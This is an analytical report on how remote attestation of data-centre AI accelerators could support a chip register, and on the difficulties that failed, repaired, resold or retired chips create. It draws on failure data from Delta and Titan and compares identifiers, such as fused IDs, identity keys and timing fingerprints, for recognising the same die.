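# Keeping the attestation record of AI accelerators that fail, are repaired or are retired

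## What attestation records, and what it misses when a chip is removed

An AI accelerator, or chip for short, is a processor built for training and running AI models. The best-known kind is the data-centre graphics processing unit (GPU). Recent chips can produce a signed report of their identity and the firmware they run, which someone can check remotely. This is called remote attestation. Manufacturers offer it mainly to customers who rent computing power and, before sending confidential data to a machine, want evidence that it is genuine and that nobody has tampered with it.

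The same reports could also support a register that lists known chips with the history and current status of each. The register is fairly easy to keep while every chip works. But when a chip breaks, goes back to the vendor or is scrapped, its reports stop. Someone then has to decide what to record about it, and an outside party has to decide whether to believe that record.

### One attestation, step by step

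Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the procedure for NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU. NVIDIA publishes little about the parts inside the chip, so they intercepted calls in the company's software to see what passed between them. With the random number that such protocols use to rule out old reports, one attestation runs like this:

1. The verifier, the party that checks reports and decides what they show, sends the chip a nonce. This is a random number that nobody could have predicted.
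2. The chip puts the nonce into a report together with its measurements, and signs the whole with a private key. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint, of a piece of firmware or a configuration. An H100 report has 64 such records.
3. The verifier checks the signature and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent. A replayed old report would contain the wrong number.
4. The verifier then establishes whose key made the signature. It follows a chain of five certificates, from the one for the signing key up to NVIDIA's root certificate. For the root it uses its own stored copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false one.
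5. It asks an online NVIDIA service whether any certificate in the chain has lost its validity through revocation.
6. It reads the driver and firmware versions from the report, downloads NVIDIA's signed list of expected values for those versions, and compares. A mismatch means that the chip is not in the expected state.

(NVIDIA's software checks the certificates before it requests the report. The order makes no difference to what a pass means.)

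A pass establishes that one particular, genuine NVIDIA chip, running firmware for which NVIDIA has published expected values, produced a signature at some moment after the verifier sent the nonce. But *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), the general description of attestation from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), also known as RFC 9334, points out that a device's state can change immediately after it produces a report. It adds that a nonce dates only the signature. The signed values may be older, for instance if the device stored them when it started up.

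A verifier can only keep the interval short. It accepts a report only if the time between sending the nonce and checking the response stays below a threshold, and it sends a new nonce every *T* hours. A chip that is removed right after responding can therefore be gone for almost *T* hours before it first misses a response. A chip that is removed and returned between two nonces may not show up as absent.

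### Who does what

Most of the field now uses the IETF architecture's names for the parties. The attester is the device whose report is being judged. The endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches for the device's ability to produce trustworthy reports. One such endorsement is a device certificate, the manufacturer's signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given device. A reference value provider supplies the expected measurements. The verifier checks the report against the endorsements and expected measurements, then passes its result to a relying party, which acts on it. For example, a bank's server releases the data, or a network lets the laptop in.

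One organisation can hold several roles. NVIDIA signs the certificates for its GPUs, publishes the expected values and runs a verification service. In the documentation for its own attestation service, Intel (2026) describes forwarding GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service for checking.

Each role on the list involves judging an existing report, and none keeps track of a device that has stopped taking part. This omission is understandable in an architecture for deciding whether to trust a machine now, but anyone who wants a history of the chips has to add that tracking separately.

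### How a factory key certifies later keys

Step 4 left out a problem. The manufacturer can certify a key at the factory, but firmware changes over a chip's life. Letting every version of the firmware handle the factory key directly would be dangerous, because one bad version could leak the key and the leak could not be undone. A common solution is the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), designed by the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes hardware security standards.

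The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) starts from a unique device secret (UDS), a value that differs from chip to chip and that only the DICE mechanism can normally read. At every reset DICE runs before the ordinary firmware does. It hashes the first measured code (FMC), which is the firmware about to start, and mixes the hash with the secret. One permitted formula is

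CDI = HMAC(UDS, H(FMC))

where H is a hash function and HMAC is a hash that also takes a secret key. The output is the compound device identifier (CDI). DICE then blocks access to the UDS and hands the CDI to the firmware. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the CDI to the UDS. And because different firmware gives a different CDI, malware that replaces the original code does not obtain the original code's identifier.

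That gives the firmware a secret, but an outside verifier cannot yet tie it to the manufacturer. Google's *Open Profile for DICE* adds certificates that make this connection. The chip derives one key pair from the UDS, and an authority certifies the public key during manufacture. The chip derives another key pair from the CDI and signs a certificate for it with the UDS private key. It then destroys its working copy of the UDS private key and starts the firmware. The firmware can repeat the procedure for the next piece of software, using its own CDI in place of the UDS, so each layer adds a certificate to the chain. A verifier that holds only the manufacturer's root certificate can therefore check a signature from a key that did not exist when the chip left the factory.

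The H100 works in much the same way. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA burns a device identity key into fuses in the silicon. The chip derives an attestation key from its fused secret and firmware measurements. The attestation key signs the reports, and the device identity key signs the attestation key's certificate.

The choice of key matters for a long-lived register because a firmware update can change the derived key but not the factory key. The Trusted Computing Group puts the relation between a device's old and new CDIs outside the scope of its specification. A register that listed chips by their derived keys might therefore treat an updated chip as a new arrival and its old entry as a missing chip.

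### Three silent chips

Suppose that a verifier sends a nonce to every chip in a cluster once an hour. One afternoon, three chips in different servers stop responding. The first has a failed power circuit and will never start again. A technician has removed the second and shipped it to the vendor for repair. The third has been sold and is on its way to a buyer abroad. Nobody has yet told the verifier or the manufacturer what happened to any of them.

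| | Dead chip | Chip at the vendor | Sold chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last report | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Answer to the next nonce | None | None | None |
| Device certificate | Not revoked | Not revoked | Not revoked |
| Actual whereabouts | In its server | Repair depot | In transit to the buyer |

The verifier sees the top three rows, and they are identical. Waiting does not help much, because a hundred missed answers from the sold chip look the same as a hundred from the dead one.

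The certificate's expiry will not show what happened to a removed chip, either. In a sample attestation result that Intel published, the chip's certificate chain expires on 31 December 9999. Revocation could provide some information, but only after someone has a reason to revoke the certificate and decides to do so.

A chip can also lack a current attestation result while it is healthy and still installed. Intel warns that its service returns no result if NVIDIA's verification service is unavailable, and that the nonce may expire during a long delay.

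A passing result can also hide a missing chip. Intel's service accepts up to eight GPUs in one request and returns a single overall pass or fail for the GPUs in that request. If a server held eight chips last week and submits evidence from seven today, the seven can pass together, and the sample result has no field for how many chips the server should contain. The verifier has to supply that number, so it needs a register.

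Deployed attestation systems are meant to help a relying party decide whether to trust a device, so missing a chip's removal is not a defect in them. In the IETF architecture described by Birkholz and colleagues, a relying party by default does not treat a device as compliant until it has a good result. A bank deciding where to send its data can therefore treat a failed report and a missing report the same way, by sending nothing. Gu and colleagues include physical removal of the GPU among the things an attacker may do under NVIDIA's threat model, and they place availability out of scope. A customer whose GPU disappears loses a service, but this does not breach the guarantee, which covers the secrecy and integrity of the data. For somebody counting chips, the removal is the event of interest, and the safe default offers no protection because a chip can be taken to a buyer without any request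 to the verifier.

The IETF document describes one case in which missing results trigger an action. Some malware stops a device from rebooting so that its owner cannot install updates. To counter this, a timer in protected hardware forces a reboot whenever fresh results about the system's health stop arriving. An outside verifier cannot reboot a chip that is in a shipping crate, but it can mark the chip "silent", meaning that the chip should have attested but did not, with no recorded reason.

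A chip that stops attesting may have broken or been diverted. If verifiers assumed that every such chip had been diverted, honest operators would face many false accusations. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) says some machines in deployed racks will inevitably fail, and warns that one bad attestation signal can lead to hardware worth millions being wrongly condemned. But someone who had sold the chips would want verifiers to assume they were broken.

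The example also assumes that the sold chip stops sending reports, which makes the problem somewhat easier than it might be. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's attestation does not address where a machine physically is. If the buyer's server received the verifier's nonces over the network and sent back the answers, the chip could continue to produce valid reports from its new location. The Trusted Computing Group suggests that a cloud operator's policy might check whether a device is in the expected data centre. That check relies on the operator's knowledge of its own supply chain and installations, so it is of little use to an outsider who doubts the operator.

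### Why an outside party would care

The simplest use of attestation is to count chips. If a cluster should hold 10,000 chips and 9,960 return valid reports, the verifier has good evidence about those 9,960 and almost none about the other 40. All 40 may be broken, but if the owner can write them off without evidence, the count shows only how many chips returned valid reports, and the owner may control more.

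Export rules concern the movement of chips as well as their number. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a US rule effective from 19 November 2026 requires licences for exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of advanced chips to certain data centres, so controls can still apply to a chip after its first delivery. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the Chip Security Act, a bill that would push chipmakers to do more against smuggling, cleared a House committee in March 2026.

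One popular proposal for verifying a chip's location depends on attestation. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald describes servers at known places that send a signal to a chip, which replies with its authenticated identity. The delay before the reply limits how far the chip can be from the server. This method cannot locate a chip that does not reply, and an owner who gets a working chip accepted as broken removes it from both the count and the location check.

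An agreement between states or companies to limit their AI computing power would have the same weak point if it relied on counting chips. Each side would want to know that the other's written-off hardware was not running at an undeclared site. A few missing chips would hardly matter, but a steady loss might, even if there were a plausible excuse for each one.

When a chip stops sending attestation reports, three questions arise. The first is whether a chip that later appears under the same name is the same chip. A repair can replace parts, and the register's entry is only as reliable as the link between the entry and the silicon. The second is what the chip's status is while it is away, and who reports it. The owner usually knows first, but also has the most to gain from a wrong answer. The third is whether anyone would notice if the recorded status were false. The Trusted Computing Group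 observes that attestation has no effect on security if the verifier only logs the results and nobody checks them, and the same could be true of a register of broken chips.

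## How many accelerators fail, get repaired and are retired

Keeping a register of missing chips is easy if a handful disappear each year and hard if thousands do. Published failure rates for data-centre GPUs do not settle which it is. They run from under 1% a year to more than 20%, and much of the spread comes from people using the word "failure" for different events:

1. A job stops. Something in the cluster went wrong and interrupted a training run, but the chips may all be fine.
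2. An operator takes a server out of scheduling, so that it gets no new work while someone reboots or tests it. The chips stay where they are and miss a few hours of attestation, or perhaps a few days.
3. A technician physically replaces a chip. The old one goes into storage or to the vendor and may be silent for weeks.
4. A chip leaves and never comes back.

Only the last two break a chip's attestation record for long. Most of the well-known numbers are about the first two.

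### Counts of stopped jobs and idle servers

The most quoted figure comes from Meta's report on training its Llama 3 language model. *Chip Failures, GPU-Weighted*, an unsigned primer on GPU reliability, cites Meta's count of 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, about 78% of them related to hardware. The primer converts this to a failure rate of roughly 9% a year.

It attributes 30.1% of the interruptions to GPU faults and 17.2% to the memory packaged with the GPU. If those shares apply to all 466 interruptions, they make about 220 in 54 days, or some 1,490 a year, which is 9% of 16,384 GPUs. The 9% is therefore a rate of interruptions, so a chip that stopped the job three times counts three times, and a chip that recovered after a reset counts the same as one that was scrapped. The primer notes that Meta's definition is broader than "the chip is dead".

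Projected failure rates for larger clusters also don't show how many chips would be lost. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an analysis of training on 504 GPUs, cites an estimate that a 100,000-GPU cluster would have a failure about every 30 minutes, or around 17,500 a year. But network links alone could fail about that often, without the loss of any chips. *MCCL* (2026), on communication between GPUs, cites an estimate that if each link between a server and its switch lasts five years on average, a cluster of that size will have its first link failure in under half an hour.

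Breaking the failures down by type is of limited help. *From Detection to Recovery* reproduces ByteDance's fault statistics for production clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs. Memory errors make up 38.9% of the faults, and GPUs that drop off their host server make up 2.0%. Both are symptoms that can end in either a reboot or a replacement.

Meta's study of servers in its research clusters covered 11 months and over 150 million GPU-hours, according to the summary in *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (2026). The two clusters had roughly 24,000 A100s, the generation before the H100. Among other remedies, Meta proposed finding and repairing the servers that kept failing, which its engineers call "lemon" nodes.

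The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes the same pattern in a cluster of thousands of GPUs. Machines that had failed before were more likely to fail again, even after repair, so the operators excluded them before large training runs. They report cutting the daily failure rate from 2% to 0.1%. Even the lower rate adds up to about 37% a year, so it almost certainly doesn't measure how many chips were discarded.

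An operator's scheduling system lists an excluded server as unavailable, but the server's chips may still be powered on and able to attest. The operator's "out of service" status therefore doesn't reliably show that a chip is silent, and a register that copied it would report some chips as missing even though they could answer a nonce at any time.

*ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, reports that IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month in its AI clusters and that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. This figure comes closer to counting hardware that leaves a cluster. The summary does not specify whether the percentage refers to servers, GPUs or all components. If it refers to servers with eight GPUs each, a 2% monthly rate could come from a much lower rate per GPU.

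### Delta: thousands of errors, six replaced chips

*Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful recent study because it reports errors and replacements for the same machines. It uses logs from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, covering 448 A100s over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days. The study covers error types that often need an engineer's attention. It merges identical messages that arrived in quick succession from one GPU, to avoid counting a single fault many times.

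| | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 448 | 608 |
| Days observed | 895 | 146 |
| Critical errors | 14,821 | 1,821 |
| Average time to service a failed server | 0.88 hours | 2.2 hours |
| GPUs replaced | 4 | 2 |
| Replacements per GPU per year (calculated) | about 0.4% | about 0.8% |

Thousands of errors occurred for every chip replaced. More than half came from the unit that manages the GPU's memory addresses, and faulty user code can trigger these errors. Others cleared after a reset, and the chips can repair some memory faults in place by switching to spare rows.

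The replacement rates are based on very few events. A standard 95% interval runs from about 0.1% to 0.9% a year for the A100s and from 0.1% to 3% for the H100s, so the data cannot show that one model needs replacing more often than the other. Delta is also used less heavily than a commercial training cluster. Its users are mostly academics, and its GPUs were busy 51% (A100) and 41% (H100) of the time on average. A company that trains on every chip for months might well see more replacements.

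The four replaced A100s would not boot, so they could not sign a last attestation report. Delta's engineers replaced the two H100s because of memory errors that the in-place repair could not fix. Those two may still have been able to attest on the day they were removed.

Most of Delta's outages were short, but one left a server unavailable for 23 hours and another for 19. A verifier that sent a nonce every hour could have recorded many missed answers in a row from a chip that nobody had removed.

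Delta's error logs don't reliably track individual chips. Cui and colleagues identify a GPU by its position, meaning its server and its address on the server's internal bus. If a technician replaces the GPU, the new one's errors are added to the old one's history.

### Titan: following GPUs by serial number

A much longer record comes from Titan, a supercomputer that ran at Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) from 2012 to 2019. Each of its 18,688 servers had one NVIDIA K20X GPU. These cards are several generations older than any in a current AI cluster, so their failure rates are a poor guide to those of today's chips. Titan's record is still useful here because the laboratory tracked the GPUs by serial number through one of the largest documented replacement campaigns.

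Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues report in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* that GPU failures started to rise in July 2015 and that, at the peak, Titan was losing an average of 12 servers a day. The cause was a manufacturing fault on the card, and the GPU chip was sound. ORNL's summary of *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* identifies the fault as corrosion in a resistor. The part was too difficult to repair, so the laboratory replaced whole GPU modules, about 9,500 by July 2017.

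NVIDIA no longer made the K20X, and the laboratory could not get enough replacements for every position. To decide which GPUs to remove, it used a model from NVIDIA that predicted failure from age, location and exposure to heat. The laboratory therefore removed many GPUs before they failed.

Min, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, studied the 19,319 GPUs installed in Titan before 2016. Of these, 4,220 had a recorded failure of one of the two main types. An uncorrectable memory error was recorded for 3,093, and a lost connection to the server for 1,127. The other 15,099 had neither on record. Even if all 4,220 were among the 9,500 older GPUs removed by July 2017, at least 5,000 of those removed probably had no recorded failure. This estimate is rough because the counts come from different analyses.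 Still, at the one site with a full public record, most of the GPUs removed in a mass replacement appear not to have failed. A verifier that treated the removal of a working chip as suspicious would have flagged thousands of legitimate removals.

Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues (2020) published the underlying data in *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*. Dash lists the fields in a related release in *Analyzing Resource Utilization and User Behavior on Titan Supercomputer*: serial number, location, time of insertion, time of removal, time spent there, whether the GPU left Titan altogether, and if so why. Most importantly, the record follows each GPU from one position to another, so an engineer can see that a card removed from one cabinet and reinstalled in another is the same card. Other research on Titan shows how easily this history can be lost. *Scalable Structural Estimation of Networked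 Infrastructure* (2026) uses the position as its unit of analysis, which suits a study of replacement decisions but merges the records of successive GPUs.

As a register, the Titan data have several gaps:

- The reason field applies only to GPUs that left for good. A GPU that someone removed, repaired and reinstalled appears as two stays with a gap between them, and no field says where it was in the meantime or what the repair involved.
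- The record ends when a GPU leaves Titan. It may give a memory error as the reason, but it has no field for whether the card then went to NVIDIA, a reseller or a shredder.
- The dates are only as good as the inventories. The serial numbers and locations come from inventory runs and failure logs, according to *The Use of Variational Inference for Lifetime Data with Spatial Correlations* (2025). A move between two inventories would have no exact time.
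- The entries carry no signatures. ORNL had no reason to deceive itself, but an outsider would have to take its word for every line.

Min and colleagues simplified the data by assigning each relocated GPU to the position where it had spent the most time. That is reasonable for studying heat, but a register that did the same would lose the record of the GPU's moves.

The largest single departure of GPUs from Titan was unrelated to failure. All its remaining GPUs left together when the machine shut down in the summer of 2019. According to *Big Iron Afterlife* (2020), from OLCF, the Oak Ridge computing facility that ran Titan, workers removed the machine and trucked it across the country to a firm that handles retired IT equipment.

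### From diagnosis to the vendor

When an error appears in Delta's logs, engineers drain the server (let its running jobs finish and give it no new ones) and then reboot it. If it passes a health check, it goes back to work; otherwise, they mark it as failed until someone has tested the GPU further and, where necessary, replaced it. On Titan, staff removed a card only after several memory errors, because healthy GPUs have them occasionally.

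*From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) presents Falcon, a system that looks for early signs of trouble in GPU clusters so that operators can inspect, drain or replace a device before it interrupts work. If such tools become common, operators will remove more chips that still work, as happened on Titan.

After removal, the owner usually asks the vendor to accept a return. The owner sends back a board or module, because operators don't swap bare dies in a data centre. *Chip Failures, GPU-Weighted* describes NVIDIA's advance replacement arrangement, in which the company ships a new unit first and the customer typically has ten days to send back the broken one. The cluster then has one extra chip for a few days. There is also no reason to send the old chip back to the same owner, because its replacement has already taken its place.

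According to the primer, chip vendors such as NVIDIA, AMD and Intel publish no field failure rates for AI chips, and the only public signal is the money they set aside for warranty claims. NVIDIA's reserve was about $2.81 billion in its 2026 fiscal year, which shows that returns are expensive but not how many there are.

The primer reports that NVIDIA can repair about 60 of every 100 returned units, based on an interview with one person in the company's returns operation. The other 40 reportedly have damage inside the package, where the GPU die and its memory are bonded together and cannot be separated in the field. No independent source confirms the figure, so it is only an order-of-magnitude guess.

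Repaired units and chips that never broke can both go back into use. *Reverse Supply Chains in Semiconductor / IC Industry*, from the same collection of notes, cites a trade blog's report that Dell, HPE and Supermicro sell certified refurbished hardware with warranties of one to two years. Reconext, a company that processes retired equipment, advertises stress tests that check GPUs in their racks before resale. These sources don't show what fraction of removed AI chips runs again, but a chip that permanently leaves one cluster may have years of legitimate use elsewhere. A register therefore has to distinguish a chip that will never return to the same owner from one that will never run again.

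### An illustrative cluster of 100,000 chips

The numbers in this example are assumptions, chosen to show scale. Suppose a cluster has 100,000 chips, its operator removes 5% of them each year, and a removed chip is away for 30 days on average before it returns or someone confirms that it will not. The average number away is the number removed per day times the days each is away:

5,000 × 30 / 365 ≈ 411

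If a fifth of the removals are permanent, 1,000 chips a year leave for good.

The 5% falls within a wide range of published rates. Delta's rates are far below 5%. On Titan, more than 30,000 GPUs passed through 18,688 positions. Their combined running time was more than 100,000 GPU-years, according to the paper's abstract, so the rate was roughly 10% a year. It was about 25% during the two bad years from July 2015.

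| Removal rate per year | Source of the rate | Removed per year | Away at any time | Gone for good, if a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | Delta, A100 | 400 | 33 | 80 |
| 0.8% | Delta, H100 | 800 | 66 | 160 |
| 5% | Assumed | 5,000 | 411 | 1,000 |
| 10% | Titan, whole life | 10,000 | 822 | 2,000 |
| 25% | Titan, July 2015 to July 2017 | 25,000 | 2,055 | 5,000 |

The Llama 3 and IBM figures are not in the table because they do not count removed chips.

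The 30-day average absence is the weakest input, because Delta's service times mostly cover draining and rebooting and don't show how long a trip to the vendor takes. If 5% of chips are removed each year, an average absence of 10 days would leave 137 chips away at any one time, and 90 days would leave 1,233. The share of chips that never return is also uncertain. If the interview figure of 60 repairable units in 100 were right and every removed chip went to the vendor, 2,000 a year would be beyond repair. Under advance replacement, all 5,000 removed chips might leave this owner permanently, although the 3,000 repairable ones would run again elsewhere.

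The number of chips away depends just as much on the size of the unit the operator ships. If the operator ships a whole eight-chip server whenever one chip fails, as many as 3,288 chips could be away, most of them in working order.

Short outages can also stop chips from attesting. Cui and colleagues estimate that a Delta server is available 99.4% of the time with A100s and 99.3% with H100s. At those rates, 600 to 700 of the 100,000 chips would be unavailable at any moment, more than the 411 that have been removed. This count is probably too high, because the estimate treats every critical error as an interruption. Some chips can also still attest while their server drains. Most of the unavailable chips would be back within a day.

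Spare chips could outnumber both groups. In a simulation of a month-long job on 608 H100s, Cui and colleagues found that the operator would need about 5% more GPUs to keep the job available 99.9% of the time. At that rate, a job on 100,000 chips would need about 5,000 spares. If the operator leaves the spares switched off, they also produce no attestations, even though nothing is wrong with them.

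Published rates do little to help an outsider judge whether an operator is reporting its losses honestly. If the true removal rate in this cluster is 4% and the operator reports 5%, it is falsely reporting 1,000 working chips a year as removed. The reported 5% would look unremarkable next to Titan's 10%.

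## What makes it the same chip

A chip can come back from repair with a new board, a new serial number and a different place in the cluster. Someone has to decide what counts as the same chip before continuing its old entry in the register.

The die is the piece of silicon that computes. The manufacturer seals it in a package with its memory and mounts the package on a board or module. A server maker installs several modules in a server. Each layer has its own identifiers, and a repair can replace one layer without replacing the others.

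A register meant to account for computing power should track chips by their dies, because a second working die adds computing power and a replacement board does not. A returning chip is therefore the same chip if it has the same die, even if the parts around it have changed. Some packages contain two dies. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* gives measurements of one such chip, NVIDIA's B200, whose 148 processors are split evenly between its dies. The register entry for a B200 would have to name both dies.

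### Where each identifier sits

| Identifier | Attached to | Who can read it | Does a dead chip show it? | Does it survive repair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fused number (ECID) | Die | Someone with access to the test pins | Sometimes | Yes, if the die stays |
| Device identity key | Die | Anyone the chip answers (public half only) | No | Yes, if the die stays |
| Module serial number | Board or module | Host software, or anyone looking at the board | Only in print | Only if the board stays |
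| Printed label | Outside of the board or server | Anyone present | Yes | Until someone changes the label |
| Server and slot | A position | The operator | Yes, until removal | Only if the chip returns to its old slot |
| Physical fingerprint | The die's behaviour | Anyone who can run code on the chip | No | Unknown |

The electronic chip ID, or ECID, is a number that the manufacturer burns into one-time fuses on the die during wafer testing, before the die is packaged. The blogger nacicankaya explains in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that it typically encodes the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on that wafer. An inspector can read it through test pins on the circuit board without opening the package. An attacker could corrupt the number by blowing more fuses, but because a blown fuse cannot be restored, changing the number to a chosen value would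 take laboratory work on each chip.

That account describes an industry standard, IEEE 1149.1-2013, not any particular NVIDIA board. An outside inspector would still need NVIDIA to confirm that the pins on its boards are usable and say what number they should return. If only the board's power circuit has failed, an inspector might be able to power the die separately and read the number, but a die with damaged test circuitry would return nothing. Anyone who has read the ECID once can repeat it, so it is good evidence only for a person who watches it being read from the chip.

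The device identity key is much better suited to remote checks, because the chip proves by signing that it holds the private key. Gu and colleagues found that on the H100, the verifier fetches the device identity certificate from the GPU itself and the certificates above it from the driver. A dead chip therefore can't supply even its public key, so someone must have stored it earlier.

The serial number identifies the board. In the manual for nvidia-smi, its command-line tool for managing GPUs, NVIDIA defines it as the number printed on each board and warns that several GPUs on one board might share it. Reading it with nvidia-smi requires an operating system or hypervisor and a working driver, according to NVIDIA's *Locating GPU Serial Number* (2023), so a dead unit's serial number has to be read from the printed copy.

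The board also has a small permanent memory, the InfoROM, which holds configuration data. According to NVIDIA's *Device Queries*, the board's part number is programmed there, and the nvidia-smi manual lists records of memory errors among the InfoROM's contents. If a vendor put a new die on an old board without clearing this memory, the new die could appear to have its predecessor's faults, while a worn-out die on a new board might look new.

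The same tool can report the chip's position by chassis serial number, slot, tray and place within the server. It can also report the chip's address on the server's internal bus, but NVIDIA warns that this address may change when someone adds, removes or moves a card.

Two other software identifiers that NVIDIA gives each GPU don't fit neatly into the table: a universally unique identifier (UUID), which appears on no label, and a 64-bit per-device identifier. The manual calls the UUID immutable but doesn't specify whether it is stored on the die or the board, so it is unclear whether a board swap would change it. An outsider also receives both identifiers through software on the owner's server. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) warns that someone with full control of the host can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's usage counters.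 An unsigned identifier that passes through the same host is no more trustworthy than those counters.

Operators tend to track hardware by serial number or UUID. *GPU Claims* lists the fields in NVIDIA's attestation results, which include the hardware model and a "universal entity ID" but not a board serial number, slot or ECID. Version 1.0 of the format also included the UUID, but versions 2.0 and 3.0 omit it. An operator's inventory and a verifier's results may therefore have no field in common, and somebody has to match them up while the chips still work.

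### Recognising a die by its behaviour

Dies of the same design differ slightly, and some differences affect their speed. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) showed how a website could use this to tell apart GPUs of the same model. A script had the GPU draw points in parallel, with a slow function for one of them, and timed the drawing. Repeating this for different points gave a pattern of timings that depended on the speeds of the individual units drawing them.

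Such a fingerprint is attractive for a register because it does not depend on a secret. Physical access to a chip can expose its keys, and Monfared and colleagues note that NVIDIA places advanced physical attacks outside the scope of its confidential computing, the protected mode that attestation supports. Someone with a copied key could take the real chip elsewhere and leave a decoy to answer the verifier.

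Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, proposed fingerprints as a defence against such decoys. Their method makes the chip's processors race one another:

1. The verifier sends a seed, a number that sets the details of the race.
2. On each processor, one thread waits for a delay that depends on the seed, then adds one to a counter that all the processors share.
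3. Each thread records the value it found in the counter. A thread that arrives early finds a low value, so the values show the order of arrival.
4. The GPU runs many rounds with different threads and delays. The recorded values together make up the fingerprint.

Tee and Happel confirmed on 8 GPUs with 16 seeds that a different seed produces a different fingerprint, so an owner can't answer a new challenge by repeating an old response. The method also assumes that nobody can calculate the right response quickly enough without the chip, which Tee and Happel have not established.

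For the main test, they rented 24 H200s, the successor to the H100, and ran the race 10 times on each GPU with each of two seeds. Each of the 480 runs took about 2.9 seconds. They used eight of every ten runs as the registered fingerprints and the other two as the later check. To identify a GPU, they added up the differences between its new fingerprint and each registered one, then chose the registered one with the smallest total.

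One new run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match from two runs raised accuracy to 100%, the figure in the paper's abstract, with a 95% confidence interval that extends down to 98.5%. An error rate of 1.5% would mean 1,500 wrong identifications in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, even if identification were no harder with more candidates. Tee and Happel expect it to be harder and to require more measurements of each chip.

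Their test also differs from the one a register needs. Every GPU they tested was already registered, so the closest match could be right. Given an unregistered chip, the same procedure would still match it to a registered one. To prevent this, a verifier would have to reject any match beyond a maximum distance. But fingerprints from a single GPU occasionally varied a lot between runs, so a strict limit would sometimes reject the right chip.

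Tee and Happel did not test whether fingerprints survive ageing, repair or a change of board. They leave stability over the chip's life to future work, including the effects of the transport, power cycling and temperature changes that a returning chip will have been through.

Other recent experiments add only a little evidence on this point. Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, timed how long each of the 142 processors on an L40, another data-centre GPU, took to fetch data from the shared cache. The pattern was unchanged after an hour at full load. It also distinguished two L40s without error, although their average times differed by only 0.28 clock cycles out of about 278. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* reports a six-hour run at full load on an RTX 5090, a consumer GPU, in which every later pattern correlated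 with the first at more than 0.999. A few hours on one machine is weak evidence about a chip that has run for three years and then spent a month in transit and at a repair depot.

Two L40s are also too few to show that every L40 is unique. The layout that Alpay and Başaran describe has room for 144 processors, two more than the L40 uses. If the pattern depended only on which two were missing, there would be at most 10,296 patterns, and some chips in a cluster of 100,000 would have to share one. The real pattern may well contain more information, but finding out would take many more chips. The two L40s also ran different driver versions, so the comparison doesn't completely separate the effects of the silicon from those of the software.

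Replacing the board might well leave a fingerprint intact, because the timed paths are inside the die. Disabling a faulty processor could change the fingerprint, and so could firmware that numbered the processors differently. Browser fingerprints are a discouraging precedent. Laor, Mehanna and colleagues (2026) note in *DRAWNAPART*, a journal version of the 2022 work, that browser fingerprints change over time until one device is confused with another. But those fingerprints include software settings, and the timing of a die may be steadier.

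Collecting the fingerprints could take a long time too. Each challenge needs a fresh seed, and the manufacturer has to record the chip's responses to it before sale. An hourly challenge for five years would use 43,800 seeds. At eight runs per seed and 2.9 seconds per run, recording the responses would take almost 12 days per chip. Two dozen seeds would take about nine minutes. Fingerprints therefore seem better suited to occasional checks, such as after a repair, than to routine attestation.

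### Six hard cases

| Case | Fused number | Device identity key | Module serial number | Slot | Same chip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die moves to a new board | Same | Same | New | Either | Yes |
| Old board gets a new die | New | New | Same | Either | No |
| New unit goes into the old slot | New | New | New | Same | No |
| Firmware update changes the derived key | Same | Same | Same | Same | Yes |
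| Chip loses its key | Same | None | Same | Same | Yes |
| Two devices present one key | Different | Same | Different | Different | No |

When a vendor moves a die to a new board, a register that identifies chips by the board's serial number records one chip as removed and another as added. The total is still correct, but the chip's history is wrong. The vendor's repair records could be used to correct it.

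Putting a new die on the old board is more dangerous. The serial number and label stay the same, so the register would continue the old entry, and the old die, which might still work, would no longer be on record. The new die has a different device identity key, so attestation would expose the change if the verifier compares that key with the one on file instead of only checking that the chip is genuine.

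A replacement normally puts a new unit in the old slot. Only a register that identifies units by position would record the new unit as the old one, as Delta's error logs did.

A firmware update can change the key that signs an H100's reports, but the device identity key stays the same, so a register that identifies chips by that key is unaffected. The register should store the device identity public key itself, not just its certificate, because a manufacturer could issue a new certificate for the same key.

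A hardware fault can leave a chip unable to use its key. The chip may still do ordinary computing, because an H100 can also run with confidential computing switched off. To a remote verifier, such a chip looks the same as a dead one, and an owner who wanted to hide a working chip could claim that its key had failed. Someone would have to read the ECID on site to identify the chip. The old entry should then continue, with a note that the chip can no longer attest.

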